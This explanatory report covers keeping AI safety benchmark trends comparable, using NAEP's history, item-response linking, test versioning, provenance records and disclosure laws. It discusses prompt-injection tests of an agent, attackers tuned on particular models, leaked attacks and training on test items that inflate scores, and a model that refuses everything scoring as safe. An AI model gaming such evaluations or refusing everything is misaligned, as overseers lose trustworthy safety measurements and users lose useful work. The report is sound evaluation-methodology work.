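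An experiment in 1988 settled much of the dispute. NAEP gave the 1984 and 1986 tests to pupils that year, so any difference in results could not come from a change in reading ability. Zwick, Beaton and colleagues (1990), in *The Effect of Changes in the National Assessment*, concluded that reading had declined only slightly by 1986, at all three ages, and had recovered by 1988. The steep falls probably arose because pupils had met the 1984 questions in a different context. The recovery counts against Chall's explanation, since schools could hardly have changed their teaching and changed it back within two years.

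The researchers admitted that they did not fully understand the results, and NAEP left 1986 out of its published trend. Their advice, quoted in *'Anomaly' in 1986 Reading Results Is Reconfirmed* (Rothman, 1990), was "When measuring change, do not change the measure." This also applies to how the questions are presented. *Statistical and Psychometric Issues in the Measurement of Educational Achievement Trends* (Zwick, 1992) attributes part of the apparent drop to the order and context in which the questions appeared. An agent benchmark can have the same problem if its tasks stay the same but its harness changes.

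### A frozen test goes stale

NAEP now has a main test that changes with school curricula and a separate long-term trend test that has stayed much the same. But a question's difficulty can change even when its wording doesn't, as Kolen explains in *Issues in Phasing Out Trend NAEP*. A science question about acid rain appeared in four rounds between 1978 and 1988 and became easier, presumably because acid rain was in the news and not because pupils knew more science. Other questions can become harder as their content becomes dated. Similarly, once an attack on an AI agent has leaked, resisting it no longer requires the same skill, even though its wording is unchanged.

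Edward Haertel, who had chaired the 1988 panel, later reviewed the trend test in *Future of NAEP Long-Term Trend Assessments* (2016). He explains that NAEP dropped science from it in 2004 because the content was seriously out of date and it was unclear how to write comparable replacements. NAEP had also twice postponed the round planned for 2016, mainly for lack of money. Where the main and long-term tests cover the same years, their trends do not quite match, much as freeze and backfill gave different results in the invented example of attack rates.

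Answer keys may also need to change. When Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) built *DeepFact*, a benchmark for checking claims in AI-written research reports, they hid claims with known answers among those they gave to specialists with PhD-level training. Working alone, the specialists labelled only 60.8% of the hidden claims correctly. After four rounds of reviewing AI agents' objections to their labels, they reached 90.9%. Freezing the first answer key would have preserved many mistakes. Revising it carries a different risk, because the models under test propose the changes and a persuasive model could get a wrong change accepted.

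Kolen also describes a more radical response from the statistician Harvey Goldstein. If some questions become easier with time and others harder, an absolute trend may mean little, and comparing groups tested in the same year might be more useful. For AI, this would mean reporting only how a new model compares with others tested alongside it. That would help someone choosing between two models, but it couldn't show whether a model meets a fixed safety threshold or whether safety has slowly declined.

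### Freezing, backfilling and running both versions

Testers can keep a trend without a statistical model by running more tests. As an alternative to freeze and backfill, they can use parallel running, in which each new model takes both the old and new versions of the test for a time.

| | Freeze | Backfill | Parallel running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs needed | New models on the old version | Older models on the new version | New models on both versions |
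| Cost | Continues as long as the trend does | Large, and returns with each new version | Double for each new model during the overlap |
| If a developer withdraws an old model | Its old score still counts | It drops out of the trend | Its old score counts only in the old series |
| Leaked or saturated items | Get worse every year | Can be replaced, though old models may then score near zero | Affect the old series, which can end after the overlap |

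The cost depends mostly on how many older models matter to the comparison. Suppose every run costs $9,600, as a large run on Terminal-Bench 4.0 did. Backfilling, or running older models on the new version, would cost $192,000 for 20 models, while running the next five models on the old version as well would cost $48,000. Backfilling gives a clearer comparison with past models, but only those that testers can still access, as METR found when it changed its task suite.

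It makes sense to run every available model on both versions of a test as soon as the new one is ready. Testers who wait until they trust the new version may no longer be able to make many of the useful comparisons.

NAEP did this in 2004, when it updated the long-term trend test. It replaced dated reading passages, removed "I don't know" as an answer in maths, and allowed extra help for pupils with disabilities or limited English. NAEP randomly assigned pupils to the old or new version. About 14,000 pupils per subject took the old version, while 24,000 took the new reading test and 22,000 the new maths test. According to NAEP's *Comparison of Bridge and Modified Assessments*, average reading scores were 2 or 3 points lower on the new version, on a 500-point scale.

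These small differences are weaker evidence than they seem. To connect the versions, NAEP set aside the pupils who had received extra help, adjusted the scores so that everyone else had the same average on both versions, and then put those pupils back. The adjustment removed any general difference in difficulty, so the remaining 2 or 3 points mostly reflect who took the test. Comparing each group's scores on the two versions is a better check, because the adjustment did not force them to match. Nearly all did, but 9-year-old boys scored 4 points lower on the new version in both subjects.

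Kolen also considers keeping a separate trend test and replacing a few of its questions at a time, under tight specifications. The main test could then change as much as needed. The AI equivalent would be a small, private set of attacks that changes slowly, alongside a public benchmark that changes often. Kolen points out that a separate trend test may also be less affected if schools start teaching to the main one. AI developers have similar reasons to train for whichever benchmark gets the most publicity.

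### How linking estimates a missing score

Linking is the cheaper method, and sometimes the only one left. It relies on a model of how test results arise, and the simplest is the Rasch model:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − b)))

Here θ is the test-taker's ability, b is the difficulty of an item, and P is the chance of success. If ability equals difficulty, P is 50%. On an attack test, θ is a model's ability to resist attacks, b is how hard a particular attack is to resist, and P is the chance that the model resists it.

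The formula is easier to use with odds, meaning the chance of success divided by the chance of failure:

P / (1 − P) = exp(θ − b)

If one model's θ is higher than another's, its odds are better by the same factor on every item, easy or hard. Linking depends on this property.

Suppose two versions of a benchmark have 200 attacks each, and 100 of those attacks appear in both. The developer has withdrawn the old model, so nobody can run it on version 2. These invented figures show the share of attacks each model resisted. Suppose also that the attacks within each column are equally difficult.

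| | Only in version 1 | In both versions | Only in version 2 | Whole version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 20% | 50% | – | 35% on version 1 |
| New model | – | 60% | 80% | 70% on version 2 |

Resistance seems to have doubled from 35% to 70%. The shared attacks make it possible to estimate how the old model would have done on version 2:

1. On the shared attacks, the old model's odds of resisting are 1 (50 to 50) and the new model's are 1.5 (60 to 40). The new model's odds are better by a factor of 1.5, which puts its θ higher by 0.41, the natural logarithm of 1.5.
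2. On the attacks added in version 2, the new model's odds are 4 (80 to 20). The old model's odds should be 4 divided by 1.5, or 2.67, which is a 73% chance of resisting.
3. Averaging 50% and 73%, the old model would have resisted about 61% of version 2.

About 26 points of the 35-point rise therefore come from an easier test and 9 from a better model. Linking gives an estimate of S(M1, V2), which developers often leave out.

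The estimate is rough because it uses only 100 shared attacks. The 95% interval for the factor of 1.5 runs from about 0.9 to 2.6, so the old model's predicted resistance to the added attacks could be from 60% to 82%. Running the old model on those attacks would give a much more precise figure.

This calculation can also be badly wrong if the shared attacks have leaked. Suppose the new model had trained on them and resisted 80% instead of 60%. The calculation would then put the old model at 50% on version 2 and the new one at 80%, an apparent improvement of 30 points instead of 9. Reusing public items to connect two versions is therefore risky for AI benchmarks, although it is the standard method in education.

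### Common items or common models

A link can also come from test-takers instead of questions. NCES's *Scale Linking and Transformation to the Reporting Metric* describes how NAEP used both kinds of link when it moved from paper to digital tests in 2017. Most of the 2017 questions had also appeared in 2015, so they linked the two years' paper tests. To link the paper and digital tests, NAEP gave each format to a random sample of pupils from the same schools and matched the results. Using two steps separated the effect of the new format from any change in what pupils knew.

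Since the reading anomaly, NAEP has preferred links through equivalent groups of pupils where possible. NAEP's *Context Effects* explains that a link through common questions assumes those questions measure exactly the same thing even when their surroundings change. NAEP also keeps questions in fixed blocks, so each one always has the same neighbours.

AI testers can do better than equivalent groups because they can run exactly the same model on both versions. Suppose the versions share no attacks, but a third model is still available and resists 50% of the attacks in version 1 and 67% in version 2. Its odds of resisting an attack have doubled, from 1 to 1 to 2 to 1. If the withdrawn model resisted 20% of the attacks in version 1, its odds were 1 to 4. Doubling them gives 1 to 2, so it should resist 33% of the attacks in version 2. This again assumes that the attacks within each version are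 about equally hard.

Testers need several common models from different developers, because a change can raise one model's score and lower another's, as the map-reduce harness did in Gringras's experiment. They should check that each model gives about the same link.

The more two tests differ, the fewer conclusions a link between their scores can support. *Equating*, the strongest form of linking, makes scores interchangeable. *Coming to Terms*, a guide to linking terminology, lists its conditions, including equivalent content, format, purpose, administration and difficulty. Two prompt injection benchmarks from different teams would not meet most of these conditions.

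Links between different tests can also become unreliable over time. Robert Linn and Vonda Kiplinger compared statewide maths tests with NAEP in 1990 and again in 1992. CRESST (1994), a research centre on educational testing, reports that the relationship was too unstable for anything but rough approximations. AI testers who worked out a conversion between two safety benchmarks on last year's models should expect to recheck it on this year's.

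### Scales for AI benchmarks

Researchers have begun to apply these methods to AI, mostly to capability tests. The broadest attempt, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), by Ho and others at the research group Epoch AI, combines existing results from many benchmarks to estimate each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty on one scale. Because some models have taken several benchmarks, the method can compare models that never took the same test, even if they were released years apart. The estimated capabilities rise in a straight line over time, although the method uses no information about dates or computing power.

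This is a good way to continue a trend after a benchmark saturates, but it inherits the faults of the published scores. If people report results from two versions of a benchmark under one name, the method will treat them as one test unless someone separates them. A straight line is also straight only in the units of the scale, which come from the formula and not from anything outside it. (Nguyen and Fithian's analysis of METR's tasks raised the same difficulty about equal steps in time horizon.)

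Another approach is to estimate how hard each question is. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation*, using results from more than 3,000 models on Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard. Their method then gives a new model only the questions most useful for estimating its ability. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, 41 of the 5,600 questions reproduced the ability estimate from the full set with an average error of 0.157, on a scale from about −3 for the weakest models to 3 for the strongest. On TruthfulQA, 48 questions gave an error of 0.064.

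Those errors come from asking fewer questions, not from changing the test. In a separate check that is more useful for trends, Li and colleagues found that question difficulties estimated on some models carried over reasonably well to newer models and unfamiliar model families. If that continues to hold, maintainers could replace a benchmark's questions gradually without rerunning everything.

The best-measured example of a constantly changing test is one for people, the Duolingo English Test, whose questions are partly generated automatically. In *Bayesian Consensus Calibration of Continuously Evolving IRT Item Banks*, Jewsbury, Nydick and colleagues (2026) analysed four quarters of the test. They estimated question difficulties separately for each quarter, linked the quarters through common questions, and compared the results with a single analysis of all the data. The two sets of difficulties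 correlated at 0.998 and typically differed by 0.129 (root-mean-square error). They also compared estimates of discrimination, which measures how sharply a question separates strong from weak test-takers, and the error for its logarithm was 0.081.

Part of the method would suit AI benchmarks well. Before linking two quarters, the software repeatedly discards the common questions that are least consistent with the rest. The same step would probably catch a few leaked attacks. But if all the shared attacks leaked together, they would be consistent with each other, and the leak would look like real progress.

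Duolingo had hundreds of thousands of test-takers per quarter, but AI testers may have a dozen models. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (Wang, Yu and Zhang, 2026) built Rasch scales from nine reference models, each of which attempted every item 40 times. The repeated attempts reduce the noise in each model's result, but they can't show whether the same items would be hard for a tenth model.

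Wang and colleagues also describe how to extend a scale when a new model is too strong for it. A search program writes items that the new model passes about half the time, and the nine reference models then attempt them to establish their difficulty. This avoids saturation, but it requires the reference models to remain available. It may also work poorly for a model far ahead of them, because if all nine fail almost every time, their results reveal little about how hard an item is. Wang and colleagues cite related work by Habba and others (2026), which fixes the difficulties of some items so that new datasets and models can be added without reanalysing the old ones.

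### Whether one scale fits every model

The simpler methods all assume that models differ mainly in how much of one ability they have. If one model is good at spotting planted instructions in email and another at spotting them on web pages, neither is simply higher on the scale. The link between two versions of the test then depends on which model's results are used to calculate it.

Li and colleagues tested how well a single scale fitted their data. The five benchmarks scored between 0.044 and 0.069 on a standard index where lower is better and anything below 0.08 is acceptable. This is encouraging, but they had first removed questions that didn't distinguish strong models from weak ones, which improves the fit. TruthfulQA, the closest of the five to a safety test, had the worst fit. It also had the worst fit, at 0.139, when they checked MetaBench, an earlier method of the same kind.

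Estimating several abilities instead of one is the obvious improvement, but it needs more data than most benchmarks have. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) tried two and three abilities on each of 14 smaller benchmarks, including the agent tests GAIA and CORE-Bench. A standard check compares repeated runs of the estimation, and a value near 1 means that they agree. Jewsbury and colleagues used a limit of 1.1, and 25 of the 28 attempts failed. The data weren't sufficient to identify the additional abilities, so these failures don't show that one ability is enough.

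The safety results give less support for a single simple scale. Wang and colleagues built separate scales for refusing harmful requests, not refusing harmless ones, following instructions and resisting sycophancy, and did not try to combine them. This was wise because a model that refuses everything would be at the top of the first scale and the bottom of the second. A more flexible formula than Rasch predicted results better only for refusing harmful requests, the category closest to an attack test.

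A richer formula can let items differ in how sharply they separate models. In the worked example, if the attacks added in version 2 separated models twice as sharply as the shared ones, the new model's advantage on them would be a factor of 1.5², or 2.25, instead of 1.5. The old model's predicted resistance to them would be 64% instead of 73%.

Adaptive attackers cause a deeper problem because their attacks have no fixed difficulty. Between April and June, Gray Swan's automated attacker became far more successful against Claude Sonnet 4.6 after practising on it, but it rarely succeeded against Sonnet 5, which it had not practised on. In the formula, b would need very different values for the two models, so it would no longer describe the attack alone. Using Sonnet 4.6 to link the April and June tests would make the June test look far harder for every model.

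Linking is more plausible for a fixed list of attacks that are not tailored to any particular model and are run in the same harness throughout. Even then, very safe models are hard to place on a common scale. If only one of 500 shared attacks succeeds against a model, the 95% interval for the odds of success extends about sevenfold in each direction, and that uncertainty carries over to every score that depends on the link. Stronger attacks would succeed often enough to measure, but testers would have to run them on the older models while those models were still available.

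## Standards for versions and provenance

Anyone who wants to freeze, backfill or link a benchmark first has to know that it has changed. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) explains that a model "safer than its predecessor" is one that "scored better on a set of evals someone built". To check such a claim, a reader needs to know whether both models were tested on the same version of those evals. Version numbers can show this. Provenance records add a machine-readable account of the data, code, settings and models behind a result.

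### A number for scores and a letter for code

Most software version numbers are meant to warn programmers that an update may break their code. Inspect Evals, the UK institute's collection of more than 200 tests, separates that warning from one about scores by giving each test a two-part version, such as 3-A. Under the project's *Task Versioning* rules, maintainers raise the number when a change could make old and new results for the same model incomparable. Examples are a repaired scoring rule, a new dataset and a reworded prompt. They advance the letter when a change affects how testers call the test, such as renaming a setting from `max_toks` to `max_tokens`. Neither part resets when the other changes, so 1-C is followed by 2-C if only scores are affected and by 2-D if the way testers call the test changes too.

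The log for MLE-Bench, which tests agents on past machine-learning competitions, illustrates the scheme. Version 3-A, from February 19, 2026, dropped a competition about whales because it was no longer available. Version 4-B, a week later, raised the time limit for each task to six minutes, which could improve scores. It also added processor and memory settings, which is probably why the letter changed from A to B.

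Dropping the whale competition counted as a bug fix, but the average score still rose because it now covered different tasks. NAAIMES recommends a version numbering in which a bug fix changes only the third and least prominent number. The Inspect Evals scheme is more useful for following a trend because it sorts changes by their possible effect on scores rather than by the type of edit.

Inspect Evals uses the MLE-Bench update as an example in its guide to comparing results. GPT-4o scores 90.9% on version 3 and GPT-5 scores 95.5% on version 4, a lead of 4.6 points. The lead falls to 3.5 points when both models are run on version 4, and to 3.1 when both are run on version 3. Inspect Evals describes the scores as illustrative, so they are not evidence about either model or the effect of the longer limit. Even if they were real, a lead of 4.6 points would be well within chance, because the first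 two scores have standard errors of 6.1 and 4.4 points.

A higher version number doesn't show whether scores went up or down, or by how much. The number can also rise for a test that hasn't changed, because tests in the same evaluation share one version. This is fairly harmless, since it only leads someone to check the log unnecessarily. The more serious failure is when maintainers wrongly think a change won't affect scores, and Gringras's failed predictions about harnesses suggest that this mistake is easy to make.

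EleutherAI's lm-evaluation-harness, the program behind the Open LLM Leaderboard, gives each task a single version number. Maintainers raise the number when a change makes new scores incomparable with earlier ones, and the program prints it next to the score. This works as well for reading a trend as the two-part scheme, because that scheme's letter has no bearing on scores. Both are less informative than SacreBLEU's signature, which lists the main settings.

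### Changes underneath the test

A task's version also doesn't cover the harness that runs it. Inspect Evals supplies the tests, but a separate program, Inspect, presents them to the model and often scores the answers. UK AISI's *Changelog* (2026) lists eleven releases of Inspect between October 6 and October 31. One changed the order of text and images in some prompts, with a warning that baselines "may shift on rerun". Another fixed two scoring functions that had given full marks whenever the correct answer became an empty string during clean-up.

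A test could stay at version 3-A through both of these changes, so someone who reads only "version 3-A" in a paper could not tell whether a run came before or after a repair. Inspect's logs also record the versions of the two software packages, so a tester who kept the log could find out.

### Fixing each part in place

A content hash, a short string calculated from a file's contents, identifies the file more precisely than a name or version number. Changing a single character changes the hash, and with the widely used SHA-256 method, it is practically impossible to find two different files with the same hash. If two testers publish the same SHA-256 hash for their task files, they used the same files, even if they labeled them differently.

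| Part of the test | What fixes it | What can still change |
|---|---|---|
| Task files, prompts and grading code | Content hash | Anything they fetch from the internet |
| Public dataset | Identifier of one revision | Whether the owner keeps it online |
| Software environment | Container digest | Packages installed during the run, and the hardware |
| Open-weight model | Hash of the weights | The program that runs the model |
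| Hosted model | Dated model identifier | Anything behind the service address |

Hugging Face gives every saved version of a dataset its own identifier, and GitHub does the same for code. Inspect Evals' *Best Practices for Evaluations* advises test writers to cite one of these identifiers, because a link to a branch such as "main" leads to whatever the owner last saved there. It also recommends giving each test case a stable ID and fixing the random seed that shuffles the cases. With stable IDs, a tester can compare two versions case by case, even if the cases appear in a different order.

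A container packages a program with the software it needs. People usually refer to a container image by a label such as "latest" or "2.0", which its owner can move to a new image. A container digest is a hash of the image, so it can't refer to any other image. But a task that downloads a package or opens a live website still depends on things outside the container, as the Terminal-Bench 2.0 maintainers found. Testers can save and hash copies of the web pages too, though a saved page may not respond to an agent's clicks as the real site would.

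Hosted models are the hardest part of an evaluation to pin to an exact version, because outsiders can't download the weights and hash them. Since October, Inspect has recorded the provider's ID for each request and response. A provider that kept records could use those IDs to look up which model had answered, but the tester would have to trust the provider's answer.

Even a hash of a model's weights doesn't identify the provider or the software that runs them, and *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) points out that both can affect the results. Testers therefore need to record how they accessed the model as well as which model it was.

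A hash can't show whether a change to a benchmark matters, because correcting a spelling mistake in a comment changes the hash as completely as rewriting every attack would. Maintainers can use a version number to indicate whether a change matters, but they may misjudge it or forget to update the number. If they publish both, readers can detect a forgotten update because the hash will have changed while the version number stayed the same.

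### General standards for provenance

Other fields have developed standards for recording where data came from. PROV, a World Wide Web Consortium standard, describes a result in terms of entities, activities and agents. In a test of the office assistant, the entities would include the task files, the saved transcripts and the final score. The activities would be running the assistant and grading the transcripts. In PROV, an "agent" is whoever is responsible for an activity, which here would be the testing organisation. The AI agent under test would usually be an entity.

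PROV also has standard links between these, such as an activity using one entity and generating another. If a tester regrades old transcripts, the record shows a new grading activity that used the same transcripts. If the tester runs the model again, the record also shows new transcripts. Anthropic did not specify in its April card whether the new score it gave Opus 4.6 on the suicide and self-harm test came from regrading old transcripts or running the model again.

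Four other standards cover parts of the same problem:

- RO-Crate packages the files from a piece of research with a description of what each file is and how they relate. A tester could use it to keep the transcripts, settings and scores from one run together.
- The Research Data Alliance, an international group that promotes data sharing, advises data owners to identify each version separately and to record how it was derived from earlier ones. For data that keep changing, it also recommends storing the dated query that selected a subset. This would suit SWE-bench Verified, since testers have used different subsets of its tasks.
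- Software Heritage archives public source code and identifies it by hashes of its contents. An identifier can point to a single file or to a whole project at one moment, and the archived copy survives if the owner deletes the original.
- Croissant describes machine-learning datasets, including their files, the files' hashes and the structure of the data inside.

None of these standards was designed for AI safety tests, so they have no standard field for an attack success rate or a model's reasoning effort. They describe how files relate better than they specify which settings testers should record.

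### A shared format for results

*Every Eval Ever* fills part of that gap with a common format for AI evaluation results. Batzner and colleagues developed the format with feedback from about 150 people and modeled the process on the Croissant project. Each record describes one run in five blocks: where the result came from, which model produced it, the settings, the scores, and optionally the individual prompts and outputs.

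Some fields address problems that have misled readers. The record distinguishes a developer's own result from an outside tester's, and a result copied from a paper from one taken directly from a run. It also specifies whether a lower score is better, because 0.31 could be good on a toxicity test and poor on a programming test. For agents, it includes the tools they had and the isolated environment they ran in.

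By May 2026, the project's public database had more than 200,000 results, covering 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks. The results had arrived in 31 formats. Software converts the logs of three widely used programs, including Inspect and the lm-evaluation-harness, so testers don't have to fill in records by hand.

Batzner and colleagues made few fields compulsory so that the database could include many older results. If a setting is unknown, the record marks it as missing rather than filling in a default. Requiring few fields makes the database much larger, but a missing field may be the one that explains why two scores differ. When two scores conflict, the database keeps both, and the format isn't meant to settle which is right. For example, the database includes two conflicting MMLU scores for LLaMA 65B, along with the programs that produced them. Contributors can't edit an accepted record,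 so they correct errors in a separate, visible entry.

### A sample record for one result

The record below is invented and describes a prompt injection test of the office assistant. It follows the general structure of *Every Eval Ever*, with more detail about attacks.

| Field | Entry | Reason to include it |
|---|---|---|
| Run | Number 412, October 14, 2026 | Separates repeated runs |
| Tester | Outside company, paid by the developer | Shows who had an interest in the result |
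| Test | Version 3-B, with a hash of the task files | Reveals changes to the tasks |
| Cases | 640, each with a stable ID | Allows comparison case by case |
| Attack | Fixed wording, one try per case, no practice on any tested model | Retries and practice raise the success rate |
| Model | Dated identifier, provider, times of first and last requests | The provider may have changed the model |
| Harness | Name, release and code revision | The harness can change when the test doesn't |
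| Environment | Container digest, no internet access | Web pages and packages change |
| Prompt and settings | Hash of the standing instructions, high reasoning effort | Both can change how often the agent obeys |
| Resource budget | 30 minutes, 8 GB of memory, 40,000 output tokens | Agents that run out of time can look safe |
| Grader | Code that checks the bank account, with its revision | A judge would need its own identifier, prompt and settings |
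| Runs left out | 12 attacks never delivered, 8 crashes | These would otherwise count as resisted attacks |
| Result | 62 of 620 attacks succeeded, or 10.0% (lower is safer) | Raw counts let readers recalculate |
| Usefulness | 81% of user tasks completed without attacks | An agent that does nothing resists everything |
| Earlier model | Run 411, with the same test and settings | Supplies the comparison that a trend needs |
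| Saved material | Hash of the transcripts and final states, open to auditors | Allows regrading |

A reader can use these entries to check how much the excluded runs might matter. If all 20 excluded attacks had succeeded, the rate would be 12.8%, and if all had failed, it would be 9.7%. The sampling margin on the main result is about 2.4 points either way, so neither assumption would change the result much.

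The "earlier model" field matters most for claims about change over time, because it points to the old model's score on the new version of the benchmark.

A test can be flawed even when its versions and files are fully recorded. The harness that Shaw audited failed to deliver most of its attacks, and it could have done so with a version number, a container digest and a hash for every file. The record would reveal the fault only if it included the number of attacks that reached the agent. Most of these entries can come directly from the harness's log, but someone has to decide to count the attacks delivered.

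### Guidance that is still in draft

The main American guidance on automated benchmarks is NIST AI 800-2. NIST published the initial public draft on January 30, 2026, and accepted comments until March 31. NAAIMES was still citing that draft in July, and NIST's recent announcements don't include a final version. NIST is now seeking comments until February 22, 2027, on a different document about how to measure the help that AI gives people.

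*NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (Smith, 2026) describes a draft that advises evaluators to document what they are measuring, make their procedures comparable across models and report margins of error. The draft treats whether to allow internet access as an especially important choice, because a model may find the answers online. It also states that automated benchmarks work best when tasks are stable over time, which many agent tasks are not.

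The NIST draft is mainly about capabilities. In its introduction, quoted in a comment from Princeton University, NIST explains this focus but adds that many of the practices also apply to other properties, such as robustness. The guidance from NAAIMES is narrower still and excludes tests of agents, red teaming, and tests of how a model tends to behave. A prompt injection test of an office assistant therefore falls outside the NAAIMES guidance for several reasons, though much of the advice would still help.

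NAAIMES distinguishes between how answers are scored and how they are produced, which is useful for studying trends. The scoring rules and graders should always be the same for every model in a comparison. The prompts and settings may differ if the aim is to find the most each model can do, because a prompt that suits one model may hold another back. Evaluators who make such adjustments should record each change, the reason for it and its effect on the results. A developer that followed this advice would have to describe its updates instead of using phrases like "routine evaluation update".

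STREAM is the most detailed reporting standard for dangerous capabilities. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *STREAM (ChemBio)* and consulted 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. Developers can use it as a checklist for what to disclose about a test, how they ran it and how the results affected their decisions. The first version covers only benchmarks of chemical and biological skills, so it leaves out attacks on agents and most other tests in a system card.

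### What the laws require

Laws have begun to require reports on AI risk, but none of the three main sets of rules for large developers clearly requires them to disclose which versions of tests they used.

California's SB 53 requires developers to publish a transparency report when they release a new frontier model (one of the most capable AI models). According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, large developers must include their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. The firm's list of requirements does not mention test versions, and a developer could probably comply with a short verdict and a few scores.

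The law also requires large developers to publish a safety framework that covers, among other things, how they follow national and international standards, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. If NIST's final guidance recommended that evaluators report versions, a developer that claimed to follow it would be expected to report them. The law also prohibits false or misleading statements but, according to an analysis for the California Assembly, exempts those that were reasonable and made in good faith. A developer that had overlooked a change of grader between two reports could probably rely on that exemption.

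New York's RAISE Act came closer to a rule about provenance. The bill the legislature passed in June 2025 required large developers to keep records of their tests in enough detail for third parties to replicate them. Developers would struggle to meet that standard without recording versions. But the bill did not require them to publish these records, and later amendments brought the law closer to California's.

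The EU's code of practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, requires model evaluations to be reproducible. This implies recording which version of a test was used, since nobody can repeat the test without knowing that. But developers send their full reports to the EU's AI Office and may publish only a summary, so the AI Office could have the information needed to check a trend while the public sees only the scores.

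### How much researchers disclose

Researchers who publish benchmarks often leave out details that others would need to repeat a result. In *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, Ghaderi (2026) scored twelve well-known papers from 0 to 1 on how well they disclosed the benchmark's identity, the harness, the model settings, the cost and the types of failure. The eight papers on agent benchmarks averaged 0.38, and the four on older, static benchmarks averaged 0.66. None of the eight fully identified the software environment with a container digest or equivalent.

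The agent papers' average is low partly because none of them reported cost in any form, though cost matters less for comparing scores. If the five items count equally, leaving out cost would raise the average only to about 0.48. Ghaderi scored all the papers alone and in one pass, so another reader might score them somewhat differently. Twelve famous papers are also not a representative sample, and a paper that introduces a benchmark differs from a safety report on a new model.

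There is less evidence about developers' reports. In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed and colleagues (2025) compared OpenAI's report on o3, Anthropic's on Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro with the STREAM standard. They chose these reports because they were among the most detailed of spring 2025, but still argue that more detail would help outside experts find ways to improve the tests. Developers with shorter reports presumably disclose less.

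### Private tests and public hashes

Keeping a safety test private can help prevent misuse as well as leaks, since detailed questions about making a pathogen could help someone make one. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members develop advanced models. Its *Issue Brief* divides information about biological safety tests into three tiers. Results on public benchmarks and the main findings can be public, detailed methods are shared with a trusted network, and private datasets and specific weaknesses of a model stay with the developer.

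Secrecy also makes methods, code and data harder for others to scrutinise, as Ghosh (2026) argues in *How to build and maintain an agentic evaluation*. For example, users found many of the defects in two programming benchmarks, Terminal-Bench 2.0 and SWE-bench Pro, because they could see the tasks. A private attack test may have just as many faults, but far fewer people are able to notice them.

Most of this conflict concerns the contents of a test, and a developer can identify a version without revealing its contents. For example, it can publish the hash of a private set of attacks with each safety report. Readers can then see whether the set has changed since the last report, but they cannot work out the attacks from the hash. If the set has changed, the developer can also report how many attacks it added, removed or reworded, and how the previous model scored on the new set, without helping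 an attacker much.

If the hashed text is short or easy to guess, such as a single yes-or-no answer, someone could identify it by hashing every likely version and looking for a match. Developers can prevent this by adding a long string of random characters before hashing and keeping the string secret. A developer could also publish the hash of one set and test its model on another, so a hash is strong evidence only if someone trustworthy can compare it with the files actually used.

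An outside evaluator with access similar to an employee's could confirm that two reports used the same attacks, harness and grader, and publish that finding without publishing the attacks. This would be more useful to readers than a longer description by the developer. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun to give a team from METR this kind of access, because it can't publish everything relevant to its safety work. METR will publish the results of its risk assessments.

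Governments can also hold the test items themselves. A NIST programme tests models on data that their developers haven't seen, starting with models that process both images and text, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*. This protects against leaks before the first test, but the provider of a hosted model receives the questions during the test and could keep them. A blind test may therefore need new questions each year. Each new set would need its own version and hash, and the older models would have to be rerun on it.
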